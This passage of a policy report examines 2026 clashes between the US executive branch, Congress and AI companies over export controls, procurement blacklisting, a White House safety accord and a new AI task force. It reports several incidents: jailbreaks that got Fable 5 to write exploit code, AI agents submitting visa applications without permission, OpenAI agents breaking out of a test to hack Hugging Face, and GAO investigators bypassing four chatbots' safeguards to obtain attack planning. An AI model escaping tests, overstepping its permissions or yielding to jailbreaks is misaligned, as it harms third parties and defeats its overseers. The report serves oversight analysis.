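The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so the blacklisting should have cut it off from Anthropic too. But the agency wanted Mythos, which Anthropic had given to a small number of agencies, banks and other firms in April because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The New York Times, relying on unnamed officials, reported that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had authorised the NSA to keep using an advanced Anthropic model. The Philadelphia Inquirer carried the report as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*.

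Those officials said that Anthropic and the government were completing a classified contract for the NSA. The contract did not include the phrase "any lawful use", and it would keep the model away from Americans' data. The White House wanted other companies to sign similar contracts.

Anthropic therefore got from the NSA much of what the Pentagon had refused, partly because the limits required the NSA to give up little. The law already bars the NSA and the CIA from gathering intelligence inside the United States and restricts what they may collect on Americans abroad.

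The other part was a shortage of chips. The newest versions of ChatGPT needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the agencies' classified networks lacked. Mythos ran more efficiently on those chips but could also run on the previous generation. Agencies that wanted a leading model on those networks therefore had few alternatives to Anthropic's.

In May, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, defended the apparent contradiction by telling CNBC that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because of its particular ability to find and repair software weaknesses. That is a fair reason to want the model, but it also implies that the government would overlook the designation when it needed the product badly enough.

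### The secret request for chips

The same report revealed that the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced chips for the spy agencies. Congress still had to approve the money. Meanwhile the administration was reprogramming $800 million, which means shifting it from the purpose Congress had funded to another.

Money alone would not solve the problem quickly. Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips need data centres with liquid cooling and a very large electricity supply, and the agencies' data centres must stay physically separate from ordinary ones. The agencies depend on Nvidia for these chips and on Amazon, whose cloud runs most classified AI models, as well as on the companies that make the models.

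Four days after the report appeared, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to the four party leaders of Congress (Lehane, 2026). He asked them to work with the administration on "strategic compute", a standing supply of chips, data centres, energy and technicians for running the best models on government business. He compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency oil stock. He cited Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory that had been ready to run OpenAI's o3 model for security research, as a success.

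OpenAI stood to gain because the intelligence agencies needed better chips to run its newest models. Lehane offered the government nothing new in return, but he reminded the leaders that OpenAI was already supplying its most powerful models and giving its strongest cyber tools to approved defenders. OpenAI's self-interest does not make his argument wrong, and Vinh Nguyen, a former chief data scientist at the NSA, also thought that intelligence agencies needed the best chips and models as quickly as the threat demanded.

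The letter is a good example of a company openly making a request to Congress, but it is less useful as disclosure. Lehane warned that models improve "on a timescale of months" while computing facilities take much longer to build. He gave no figure for how much of that improvement came from OpenAI's own models doing research. A legislator deciding how many chips to buy would want to know that, because faster research would make any purchase obsolete sooner.

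### The June export controls

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected defenders of computer networks. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, used either model, inside or outside the United States.

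Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the US government's directive, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. It could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that officials had described their security concern only verbally and without specific details.

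The concern turned out to come from Amazon. Its researchers had used prompts that got round Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that older models could identify the same flaws, and that all eight of the weaker models it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, two of them from OpenAI, so other researchers could check it.

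The legal basis was also doubtful. The government published neither the order nor its reasoning, and Just Security named the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. Under that act, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for an activity that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

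Lawfare pointed out that nobody had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model before. A model's weights are the easiest thing to control, but a rule about exporting them would not reach ordinary customers, who send questions to Anthropic's computers and receive only the answers. A writer in the Harvard Law Review considered whether each answer might count as controlled technology, but objected that the department's letter had targeted the models, not their answers.

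The directive also went against Trump's policy of ten days earlier. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 had disclaimed any mandatory licence for releasing a model, yet Anthropic now needed a licence before it could sell to foreigners. The R Street Institute called the directive the preclearance regime that the executive order had ruled out. Officials could reply that the disclaimer covers only section 3 and leaves other laws untouched. That is probably right legally, but it means that a company should not rely on the word "voluntary" in the executive order.

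### How the controls ended

On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 approved American companies and federal agencies. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what the company had done to satisfy the government. That month the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small number of approved partners. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026, for CNN) reported OpenAI's objection that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

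Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, a smaller model that screens requests, and said the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although no law requires the government to approve an AI model.

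In return, Anthropic promised to look harder for security risks, report malicious use and cooperate with officials on these two models and future ones, according to the summary of Lutnick's letter in the AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. Commerce could restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. In its own announcement, Anthropic offered the government early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, staff to work beside the government's testers, and "a significant compute allocation" for joint research.

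Companies usually try to obtain computing power, but here Anthropic supplied it to the agencies. Although the NSA needed Anthropic's model and the agencies were short of chips, Anthropic had to offer more than they did.

The technical repair was probably only part of the reason the controls ended. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same things, blocking the technique added little security. The wider commitments gave officials a say in the company's future releases, which they had lacked on 12 June. However, Anthropic had been testing models with the government for nearly two years, and it described some of the commitments as a continuation of that work.

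The announcement did not commit Anthropic to report how fast its research was going, or to tell Congress anything. It promised early access to models before a broad release, so a model that the company kept for its own staff could fall outside the promise. Anthropic did ask for strong regulation that would apply equally to all leading developers, through a "durable, transparent process". It had also said on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law with fair procedures.

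### Two rulings and a pending petition

The blacklisting led to two lawsuits because it rested on two statutes. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic on the supply chain risk designation made under a defence procurement law. She found that the law did not support the designation and that the government had punished the company for speaking publicly, which she called "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

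Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. As the commentary site Popular AI (2026) summarised the distinction in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, a customer may reject a supplier's terms, but the government may not use unrelated powers to punish a supplier for refusing to change them.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The majority found "ample support" for Hegseth's conclusion that Claude posed a security risk. It reasoned that Anthropic could influence the software because it had trained the model and could in theory send updates to it. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, the version for government customers, after delivery. The majority also rejected the argument that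 a supplier must act with malice to count as a risk.

Almost any company that trains and updates a model would meet that test. The trade association CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) called the result troubling for contractors. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

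The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. No public report had announced a decision by early December, so the surviving designation remained in force.

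Michael repeated the charge on television on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He said the company's terms forbade weapons development and battlefield management, a much wider ban than the two exceptions Anthropic had described. The shares were already falling from their first-day peak, so the effect of his remarks on the price is unknown. A company with public shareholders has one more reason to avoid quarrels with officials, as Bove (2026) noted in July, when Anthropic was still preparing to list, in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

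### Who had the upper hand

An agency is captured when it serves the company it ought to oversee. The events of 2026 offer little direct evidence of capture and plenty of the opposite. The executive branch cut Anthropic off from military contractors, took its best product off the market in an evening and obtained promises about its later models. According to Politico, Amodei had resisted informal requests to withdraw Fable 5 before the binding order forced him to do it.

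Yet officials could not do without the best model for long. The Pentagon used Claude in a war after falling out with Anthropic, and the NSA kept Mythos and accepted limits that the Pentagon had treated as intolerable. Each side constrained the other. The executive had most power over whether a company could sell, and the company had most power when its product was one that nobody else could supply.

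AI-driven acceleration could shift that balance towards the companies. If one company's research pulled far ahead, all its products would be as hard to replace as Mythos was for the NSA. An executive branch that feared such dependence might act earlier and more harshly.

Officials also pursued different aims. Hegseth blacklisted a supplier that Wiles then let the NSA keep, and Lutnick's department shut down models that other officials were eager to use. These disagreements gave Anthropic some room to manoeuvre. But the officials all served the same president, so their disagreements are a weak substitute for a check from outside the executive branch.

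The public record probably understates cooperation, because court disputes leave filings that private agreements do not. Joseph Nacchio never proved that the NSA had punished Qwest for refusing its request. Anthropic did persuade a judge that the Pentagon had retaliated against it, partly because its argument with officials had been public. Much less is known about OpenAI's dealings with the agencies because they have caused less open conflict.

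Retaliation for public speech could also discourage disclosure, because a company that had watched the dispute might decide it was safer to raise a worry privately with officials than to publish it. Anthropic still released its acceleration figures in September and let METR publish a redacted assessment in November, but it had a court ruling in its favour and very large commercial revenue. A smaller developer that depended on defence contracts would take a much greater risk by being as open.

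### What Congress authorised, funded or learned afterwards

| Step in 2026 | Legal power or money behind it | What Congress knew, on the public record |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, March | Two procurement statutes that Congress had passed | The dispute was already public |
| OpenAI signs with the Pentagon | The Pentagon's ordinary power to buy services | Terms became public after the signing |
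| NSA keeps using an Anthropic model | Permission from the White House chief of staff | Not known; the press reported it in May |
| $800 million for faster access to computing capacity | Money voted for other purposes | Not known in detail, though some members shared the worry about chips |
| $9 billion for chips | Needs a vote in Congress | The request was secret until the press reported it |
| Export controls, 12 June | An export law of 2018, on a disputed reading | House members asked for the legal basis six days later |
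| End of the controls, 30 June | The commerce secretary's letter | Terms became public after Anthropic had agreed to them |

Congress had passed the laws the executive relied on, but it had not voted on these uses of them. Legislators entered the export dispute late. In a letter of 18 June, a group of them asked the Commerce Department to identify every legal authority it had relied on and to say whether other agencies had taken part as the rules required (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). By then customers had gone without the models for most of a week.

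Congress was in the strongest position over the $9 billion, because the agencies could not spend it without a vote. Agencies must normally notify the relevant committees before they move large sums, and the NSA's duty to keep the intelligence committees informed should cover its use of Mythos for spying. Some members may therefore have known much more than the public record shows. But a briefing on chips need not cover how fast the companies' research was going.

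An October Senate bill would direct the defence secretary to set new reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

Defense Daily's *Trump Directs Federal Contractors To Work With White House* reported that the president issued an executive order in November requiring federal contractors to tell the White House when Congress asks about their work for executive agencies. If officials forbid a contractor to share information "protected by executive privilege", the contractor must obey at once. Executive privilege is the president's claim to keep some internal deliberations from the other branches.

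Under this order, the executive can demand a company's silence even if the company has not offered it. If a committee asked Anthropic how the NSA uses Mythos, the company would have to notify the White House before it could safely answer. A question about the speed of Anthropic's own research is different, because those figures belong to the company and do not describe work for an agency. But if the company had included them in a confidential briefing, officials could claim that the briefing was privileged, and a cautious company lawyer might advise against handing over the figures. A committee could still subpoena the original data from the company.

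## The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Anthropic made its own promises to the Commerce Department in June, and on 29 September 2026 six companies made a common set at the White House. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as did the president of OpenAI and President Trump. Trump posted it on Truth Social, his social network, so its wording is public, unlike that of the August framework for reviewing models.

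Several guests did not sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* named Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and two executives of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and spy agencies. The accord therefore leaves out at least one company, Microsoft, that agreed in May to let CAISI test its models.

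### What the companies promised

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), from a conservative news site, quoted the main clauses. Each company agreed to four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of its models during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. (Alignment is the degree to which a model does what its developers intend.) The controls must also keep models from hacking into other systems.
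2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all this and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write common standards.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Its text only allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. A company that ignored the accord might still face action by the Federal Trade Commission, which has long treated broken public promises to consumers as deception. That case would be harder to make for a promise about internal safety controls than for one about customers' privacy.

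Participants disagreed about how much they had achieved. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks credited Trump's leadership for the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### Where a report on research speed would go

None of the four layers requires a company to report AI-driven acceleration to anyone. The reports that the accord does require go only to the company's own board, not to a government agency, Congress or the public.

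The accord covers more than the NSA's review of models under Executive Order 14409 in one respect, because monitoring has to start during training and so includes undisclosed models that a company never plans to release. The list of areas is also open-ended, and a company could add the automation of AI research.

But the outside auditor has to judge whether the controls work, and a company can have excellent controls while its research doubles in speed. The auditor could honestly give a clean report to a company where an undisclosed model does much of the research, if the model never breaks into anything and stays inside its permissions. In its work at Anthropic, by contrast, METR set out to measure the pace of research. The accord does not commit any signatory to a similar exercise or to publishing the result.

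The board committee could still be useful. On the day of the signing, according to Basu, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Independent directors who heard directly from the safety team could have objected. But they would owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, who may gain from the faster research.

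The quality of the audits depends largely on the companies. The accord neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method (Kumari, *US AI accord*). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, described a "giant loophole" in the deal and asked who would audit the AI auditors. Her question is a good one, though her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would profit from stricter requirements. For company accounts, Congress answered it in 2002, after the Enron fraud, by creating a board that inspects audit firms. Listed companies must also publish their audited accounts. The accord has no equivalent of the board or the publication requirement.

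### The Speaker at the table

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, joined Trump and the executives in their closed-door meeting at the White House that day, according to *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* from MeriTalk, a government technology news site. A Reuters photograph in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) shows him at lunch with them.

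As Speaker, Johnson belongs to the Gang of Eight, so the people who know most about AI acceleration met one of the legislators with the best access to secrets. Neither account reports that anyone discussed the speed of their research with him, and neither mentions a Democratic leader. In 1944, by contrast, the War Department told the leaders of both parties about the atomic bomb. Attending a meeting also doesn't give a legislator a document to show colleagues or a right to later updates.

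### The task force and its charter

In September, Trump had already rejected calls for broader regulation and promised to appoint an AI "czar" and use the existing criminal and civil justice system to look for wrongdoing. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the federal government's approach to AI.

The force is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose office coordinates the American spy agencies. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, who runs research and engineering at the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, who heads the Office of Personnel Management. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members, according to Hindustan Times, and Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part as outsiders. None of the four leaders comes from the Commerce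 Department, which houses CAISI, and none of the people named is a serving legislator.

The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Wiles reportedly let the NSA keep using an Anthropic model after the Pentagon had blacklisted the company.

Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the force adopted its charter on 15 October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counted the 120 days for the force's report from that date, which makes it due on 12 February 2027. If the 120 days were counted from the announcement, the report would be due on 1 February.

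The White House has not published the charter, and press accounts are the only source for its contents. According to those accounts, the final report must cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation. The force will also look at particular sectors, such as energy, finance, farming and the water supply. Its work has four main parts:

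| Work | Who does it | Subject | Would it show how fast AI research is going? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up to the accord | Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director | The six companies' promises | Only if the companies or officials add it to the standards |
| Reporting system | Michael | Early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and other problems | Not by itself |
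| Risk report | The president's science advisers | Cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technology with both peaceful and harmful uses; "model control and accountability" | Possibly, under the last subject |
| Final report | The whole force | Risks, standards and the government's role | Possibly |

The last column is a judgement based on the published descriptions. According to a White House account that Bloomberg reported and Stan repeated, participants in the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

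### Mandatory reports of incidents

The charter does call for the force to examine one possible legal duty, which would require companies to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards.

The force already had a case involving Anthropic, whose AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Clayton said officials immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. The force's four leaders then warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification.

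A duty to report such incidents would give the government information that it now gets only when a company volunteers it or a victim complains. But it would not cover a gradual acceleration in research. An agent that fills in a visa form without permission has done something on a particular day that a lawyer can describe in a notice. If a company's models gradually double its pace of research over six months, there may be no such day, and the people involved would see nothing wrong. The rule would need a separate trigger for acceleration, such as a regular report or a measured threshold.

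Michael is an awkward choice to build the system, because he had spent much of the year defending the Pentagon's case against Anthropic and was still criticising the company on television in November. A company that has to disclose its mistakes to an official in a legal fight with it will be tempted to disclose as little as the rule allows. Disclosing to a body outside that fight, such as CAISI, would avoid this problem.

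It is also unclear who else would see the reports. The published descriptions name "the government", meaning executive agencies, as the recipient and leave out Congress.

### An intelligence chief in charge

Clayton is an unusual intelligence chief. He is a lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, during Trump's first term, and he had been director of national intelligence only since the summer. But his office gives him access to what American agencies learn about foreign laboratories, which a civilian regulator lacks. If an American company told him that its research had doubled in speed, he could judge whether a Chinese rival was keeping up.

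The answer is also more likely to stay secret because the director is legally responsible for protecting intelligence sources and methods. His staff would probably classify any comparison of the company's figures with China's progress.

The law also requires the director to keep the intelligence committees fully and currently informed of intelligence activities, so he might tell them more than the head of a civilian agency would. But a policy task force probably does not conduct intelligence activities, and Clayton could claim that he heard the figures as an adviser to the president.

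The force also raises an older worry, because intelligence agencies have turned their powers on domestic targets before, as the Church Committee documented. On 17 October Clayton told the television host Lara Trump that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat". The force supervises companies' products, which is very different from reading protesters' telegrams. But an intelligence chief now leads a body that monitors American companies, and Congress meant to keep those roles apart when it denied the CIA police powers.

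Clayton's main defence of the arrangement is that it keeps the government informed without delaying development. MeriTalk (2026) quoted his call for a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue in which "the government is informed, but we're also not holding people back". He had also told the Wall Street Journal that falling behind would increase the risks from America's adversaries and that being first would help the country deal with them, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026).

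This is a reasonable answer to people who want to slow AI research, but a much weaker one to people who want Congress to know how fast the research is going, because a closed committee briefing would not hold any company back. Clayton seems to consider the government informed if the executive branch is.

He has said he expects ways of governing AI to develop through dialogue, and has pointed to the risk-management models of the SEC and the Federal Reserve. The SEC requires companies to publish what investors need to know. The Federal Reserve supervises banks and keeps confidential most of what its examiners find, because publishing a weakness could start a run on the bank. An AI regime that borrowed mainly from bank supervision would resemble executive-only disclosure, while one that borrowed from the SEC could make a company's research speed public.

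Kupor wanted more checking than the accord provides. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reported his suggestion that auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance and enforce the law. He added that officials would not simply take the companies' word that they had done the work. His proposal would close part of the gap Desai identified, though the verifying officials would all work for the president.

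### The objections in Congress

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, told CNN that the initiative lacked a durable strategy backed by authorisation from Congress. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, questioned whether it would produce concrete protections or amount to a public-relations exercise.

Defenders can reply that the force only advises. It needs no authorisation to write a report, it has 120 days to do so, and Congress can enact its recommendations or ignore them. On this view, Gottheimer's question is premature because nobody can tell whether the advice will lead to anything until the force has given it.

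That reply is a stronger answer to Gottheimer than to Trahan. The president set up the force with a social media post, and he can change its charter or dissolve it just as easily. If it builds a good reporting system, the next president may discard it. The force also does not behave quite like an advisory body. Ferguson's agency can investigate AI companies and Michael's department buys their models, so when they warn companies about late notification, the companies have good reasons to treat the warning as an order.

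Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, was friendlier and welcomed Clayton's appointment as a sign that the administration was taking the technology seriously. But he added, "We still do not know what authority this new role will have", and he did not know whether it would include reviewing the most advanced models. As a member of the Gang of Eight, Warner would have been an obvious choice if officials had wanted to explain the plan to any Democrat in advance.

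Outsiders' participation may eventually force some openness. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 generally requires committees that advise the president and have members from outside the government to hold open meetings and release their papers. Officials could argue that Rice is a participant, not a member. A court might have to decide, and a lawsuit could easily take longer than the force's 120 days.

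### The record up to December

The most visible development after October was a second task force, in the Justice Department. According to *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Bracewell, a memorandum of 13 October set it up and the department announced it on 5 November. The task force coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI and is the department's main contact with Clayton's group. If it asks, prosecutors should notify it before seeking charges in such cases. It will also help advise on legislation that promotes AI "without burdensome regulation".

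Clayton and Kupor both rely on existing law to hold companies responsible, so this second body could matter more in practice than the accord. But a prosecutor needs to suspect an offence, and it is not an offence to do research quickly.

By early December, the Super Intelligence Force was not known to have published interim findings or the official text of its charter, or to have held a public consultation. Trump had said in October that the force would deal with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as companies. It may be doing so in private meetings. Its final report goes to the president and his chief of staff, and published accounts of the charter do not mention any duty to send the report to Congress or release it.

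## What Congress was told in 2026, and whether it should be told more

The Super Intelligence Force reports to the president, but Congress had other sources of information in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic gave classified briefings to committee staff, witnesses testified in open hearings, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a 2024 Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, met legislators in private. Most of these sessions dealt with hacking and Chinese theft. AI-driven acceleration came up mainly in public, raised by outsiders without access to the companies' data.

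| Date in 2026 | Who heard what from whom | Main subject | Did acceleration come up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April | A House Oversight subcommittee met company executives and academics | AI's effects on the country; fears about Anthropic's Mythos model | Not reported |
| April | OpenAI and Anthropic separately briefed House Homeland Security staff in classified sessions | New models' hacking ability; Chinese copying of American models | Not reported |
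| 4 June | Industry and civil liberties witnesses testified to a House cybersecurity subcommittee | Security of software and infrastructure | In passing |
| July | Former officials testified to the House Intelligence Committee | Foreign theft of AI technology | Not reported |
| 16 September | Hinton and others privately briefed members of both chambers | Loss of control over AI | Hinton raised it with reporters afterwards |
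| 30 September | Daniel Kokotajlo testified to Senator Josh Hawley's subcommittee | Dangers of advanced AI | Yes, directly |

The last column reflects only public accounts. Members may have asked about acceleration in a closed session without anyone reporting it.

### Briefings about hacking and theft

The April briefings covered Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. OpenAI said it had briefed several House and Senate committees that week, as well as the White House. Anthropic said it regularly briefed congressional staff on "model capabilities and their national security implications". The companies were therefore talking to Congress as well as the executive branch, and some of those conversations may have touched on research speed.

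Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the Homeland Security Committee, said such meetings helped make sure that "Congress is asking the right questions". The meetings can do that for subjects a company chooses to bring up, but a committee that depends on the companies to learn what to ask could easily miss what they leave out.

Members were already uneasy about AI. At the Oversight roundtable on 16 April, a Republican congressman asked whether anyone on the panel thought the AI race might lead humanity to destroy itself, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an account on the website of the Office of Rep. Dave Min. The account includes no question about how much research AI models were doing.

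At the June hearing, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, told members that leading developers already had information-sharing agreements with government agencies (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). His opening statement did not explain what the agreements cover or whether Congress sees any of the information. Another witness mentioned Google's figure that AI generates 75% of its new code, but he was worried about flaws in the code.

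The subcommittee's chairman, Andy Ogles, promised to watch how CISA carried out its part of Executive Order 14409. The NSA has the larger part, but it answers mainly to the intelligence and armed services committees. The House Intelligence Committee took up espionage against AI companies in July. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* that former officials thought American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology.

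### Acceleration in open session

Legislators can ask about acceleration without a secret briefing. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, asked about strategic surprise from automated AI research at an open House hearing in June 2025. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, thezvi thought Moran got a real answer.

The subject reached the Senate in September 2026, after a researcher named Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives in a race to build self-improving systems. The next day Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, told OpenAI's Sam Altman that his subcommittee on disaster management was investigating the company. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reported that the inquiry concerned an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and models. OpenAI's agents had broken out of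 a test in July and hacked the site. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, also wrote to Altman seeking information.

Hawley's inquiry began with a hacking incident, but the hearing on 30 September covered more than that. Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI, told the subcommittee that Anthropic and OpenAI planned to reach superintelligence by automating AI research. He put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at about 50%. In that future, he said, people would be like the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AI, and would rely on AI-written explanations to follow events (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). This was a former insider's forecast, and no public account describes a session in 2026 where a company took legislators through its own acceleration data.

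Hinton's briefing two weeks earlier left a thinner record because it was not a hearing, so nobody took minutes or testified under oath (HuffPost Greece, *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders invited members of both parties to discuss what he called the "extraordinary dangers" of AI (Curi, *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, 2026). John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican who came (SBS News, *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실*, 2026). Afterwards Hinton told reporters that "AI is designing better AI" and that Congress had perhaps a year to act (NDTV Profit, *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*, 2026). He probably said much the same in the briefing, but the public cannot verify this.

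Even legislators who wanted secret briefings did not always ask about research speed. On 14 September Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on model testing, Chinese access to American technology and AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026). He did not list research speed, although Anthropic's Dario Amodei had published his call for companies to slow down two days earlier. It is unclear whether the administration agreed to the briefing.

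In November, Democrats won majorities in both chambers, and they take control in January 2027. Moran and two Democrats launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, with more than two dozen members who plan to give Congress quick assessments of serious AI incidents. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) also reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Lori Trahan was adding disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement to her FRONTIER Act. The caucus, however, is an informal group and has no power to demand documents.

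### Why legislators have a claim to know

Congress decides how much money the agencies get and what they may do with it. Suppose a committee gives a testing office enough staff for two years on the assumption that companies will build ten important models in that time. If the pace of research doubles, the office may have to test twenty, or ten that are far harder to test. Without the companies' figures, the committee has no reason to budget differently.

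Legislators can also use their own investigators to look for misuse by the executive, which has little incentive to report it. At the request of Maggie Hassan, a Democratic senator from New Hampshire, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in the spring of 2026. After bypassing the safeguards, investigators got usable help with planning an attack from each of them in under 12 hours, as CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) and other outlets reported. Congress learned this without relying on the White House or the companies' own tests. But the GAO could run the tests because anyone can use those four products, and it can't test an undisclosed model.

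Disclosure also affects representation. Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, told the April roundtable that constituents were looking to the people they had voted for, not to companies, to protect them. When only the president's officials know about AI acceleration, people who voted for the other party have no representative among those informed.

In its 2024 roadmap, the Senate AI Working Group, led by Schumer, encouraged the executive branch to share updates on its AI work "in a timely fashion and on an ongoing basis", but this did not oblige it to do so. Two years later, Ashley Gold reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026) that Democrats were still pressing the White House about a framework it had kept secret.

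### Leaks, trade secrets and share prices

Every additional person who knows a secret is another target for foreign spies, and the witnesses in July thought American defences were already too weak. The size of this risk depends on what legislators learn. METR has already published its estimate of Anthropic's pace, and a legislator doesn't need the methods behind it to set a budget or write a reporting law.

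Trade secrets are a harder problem, because a company has less protection against Congress than against an agency. A federal employee who reveals a trade secret without authority can go to prison, while the Constitution protects a senator who reads one out in debate. A committee could reduce the risk by sending cleared staff to read the evidence at the company's offices and report only their conclusions. Companies already accept something similar from outside evaluators. Some risk would remain, so a company would be right to ask for written rules before opening its files.

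Acceleration figures could also move share prices, particularly now that investors can trade Anthropic's shares. The STOCK Act of 2012 makes clear that members of Congress and their staff may not trade on what they learn through their work, but it is hard to enforce. Several senators' households sold shares in early 2020 around the time of private briefings on the coronavirus. Prosecutors investigated but charged none of them. Publishing the main figure when legislators receive it would remove most of their trading advantage. The same risk applies to NSA officials, who may also own shares, so it doesn't justify telling only them.

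### Expertise and party politics

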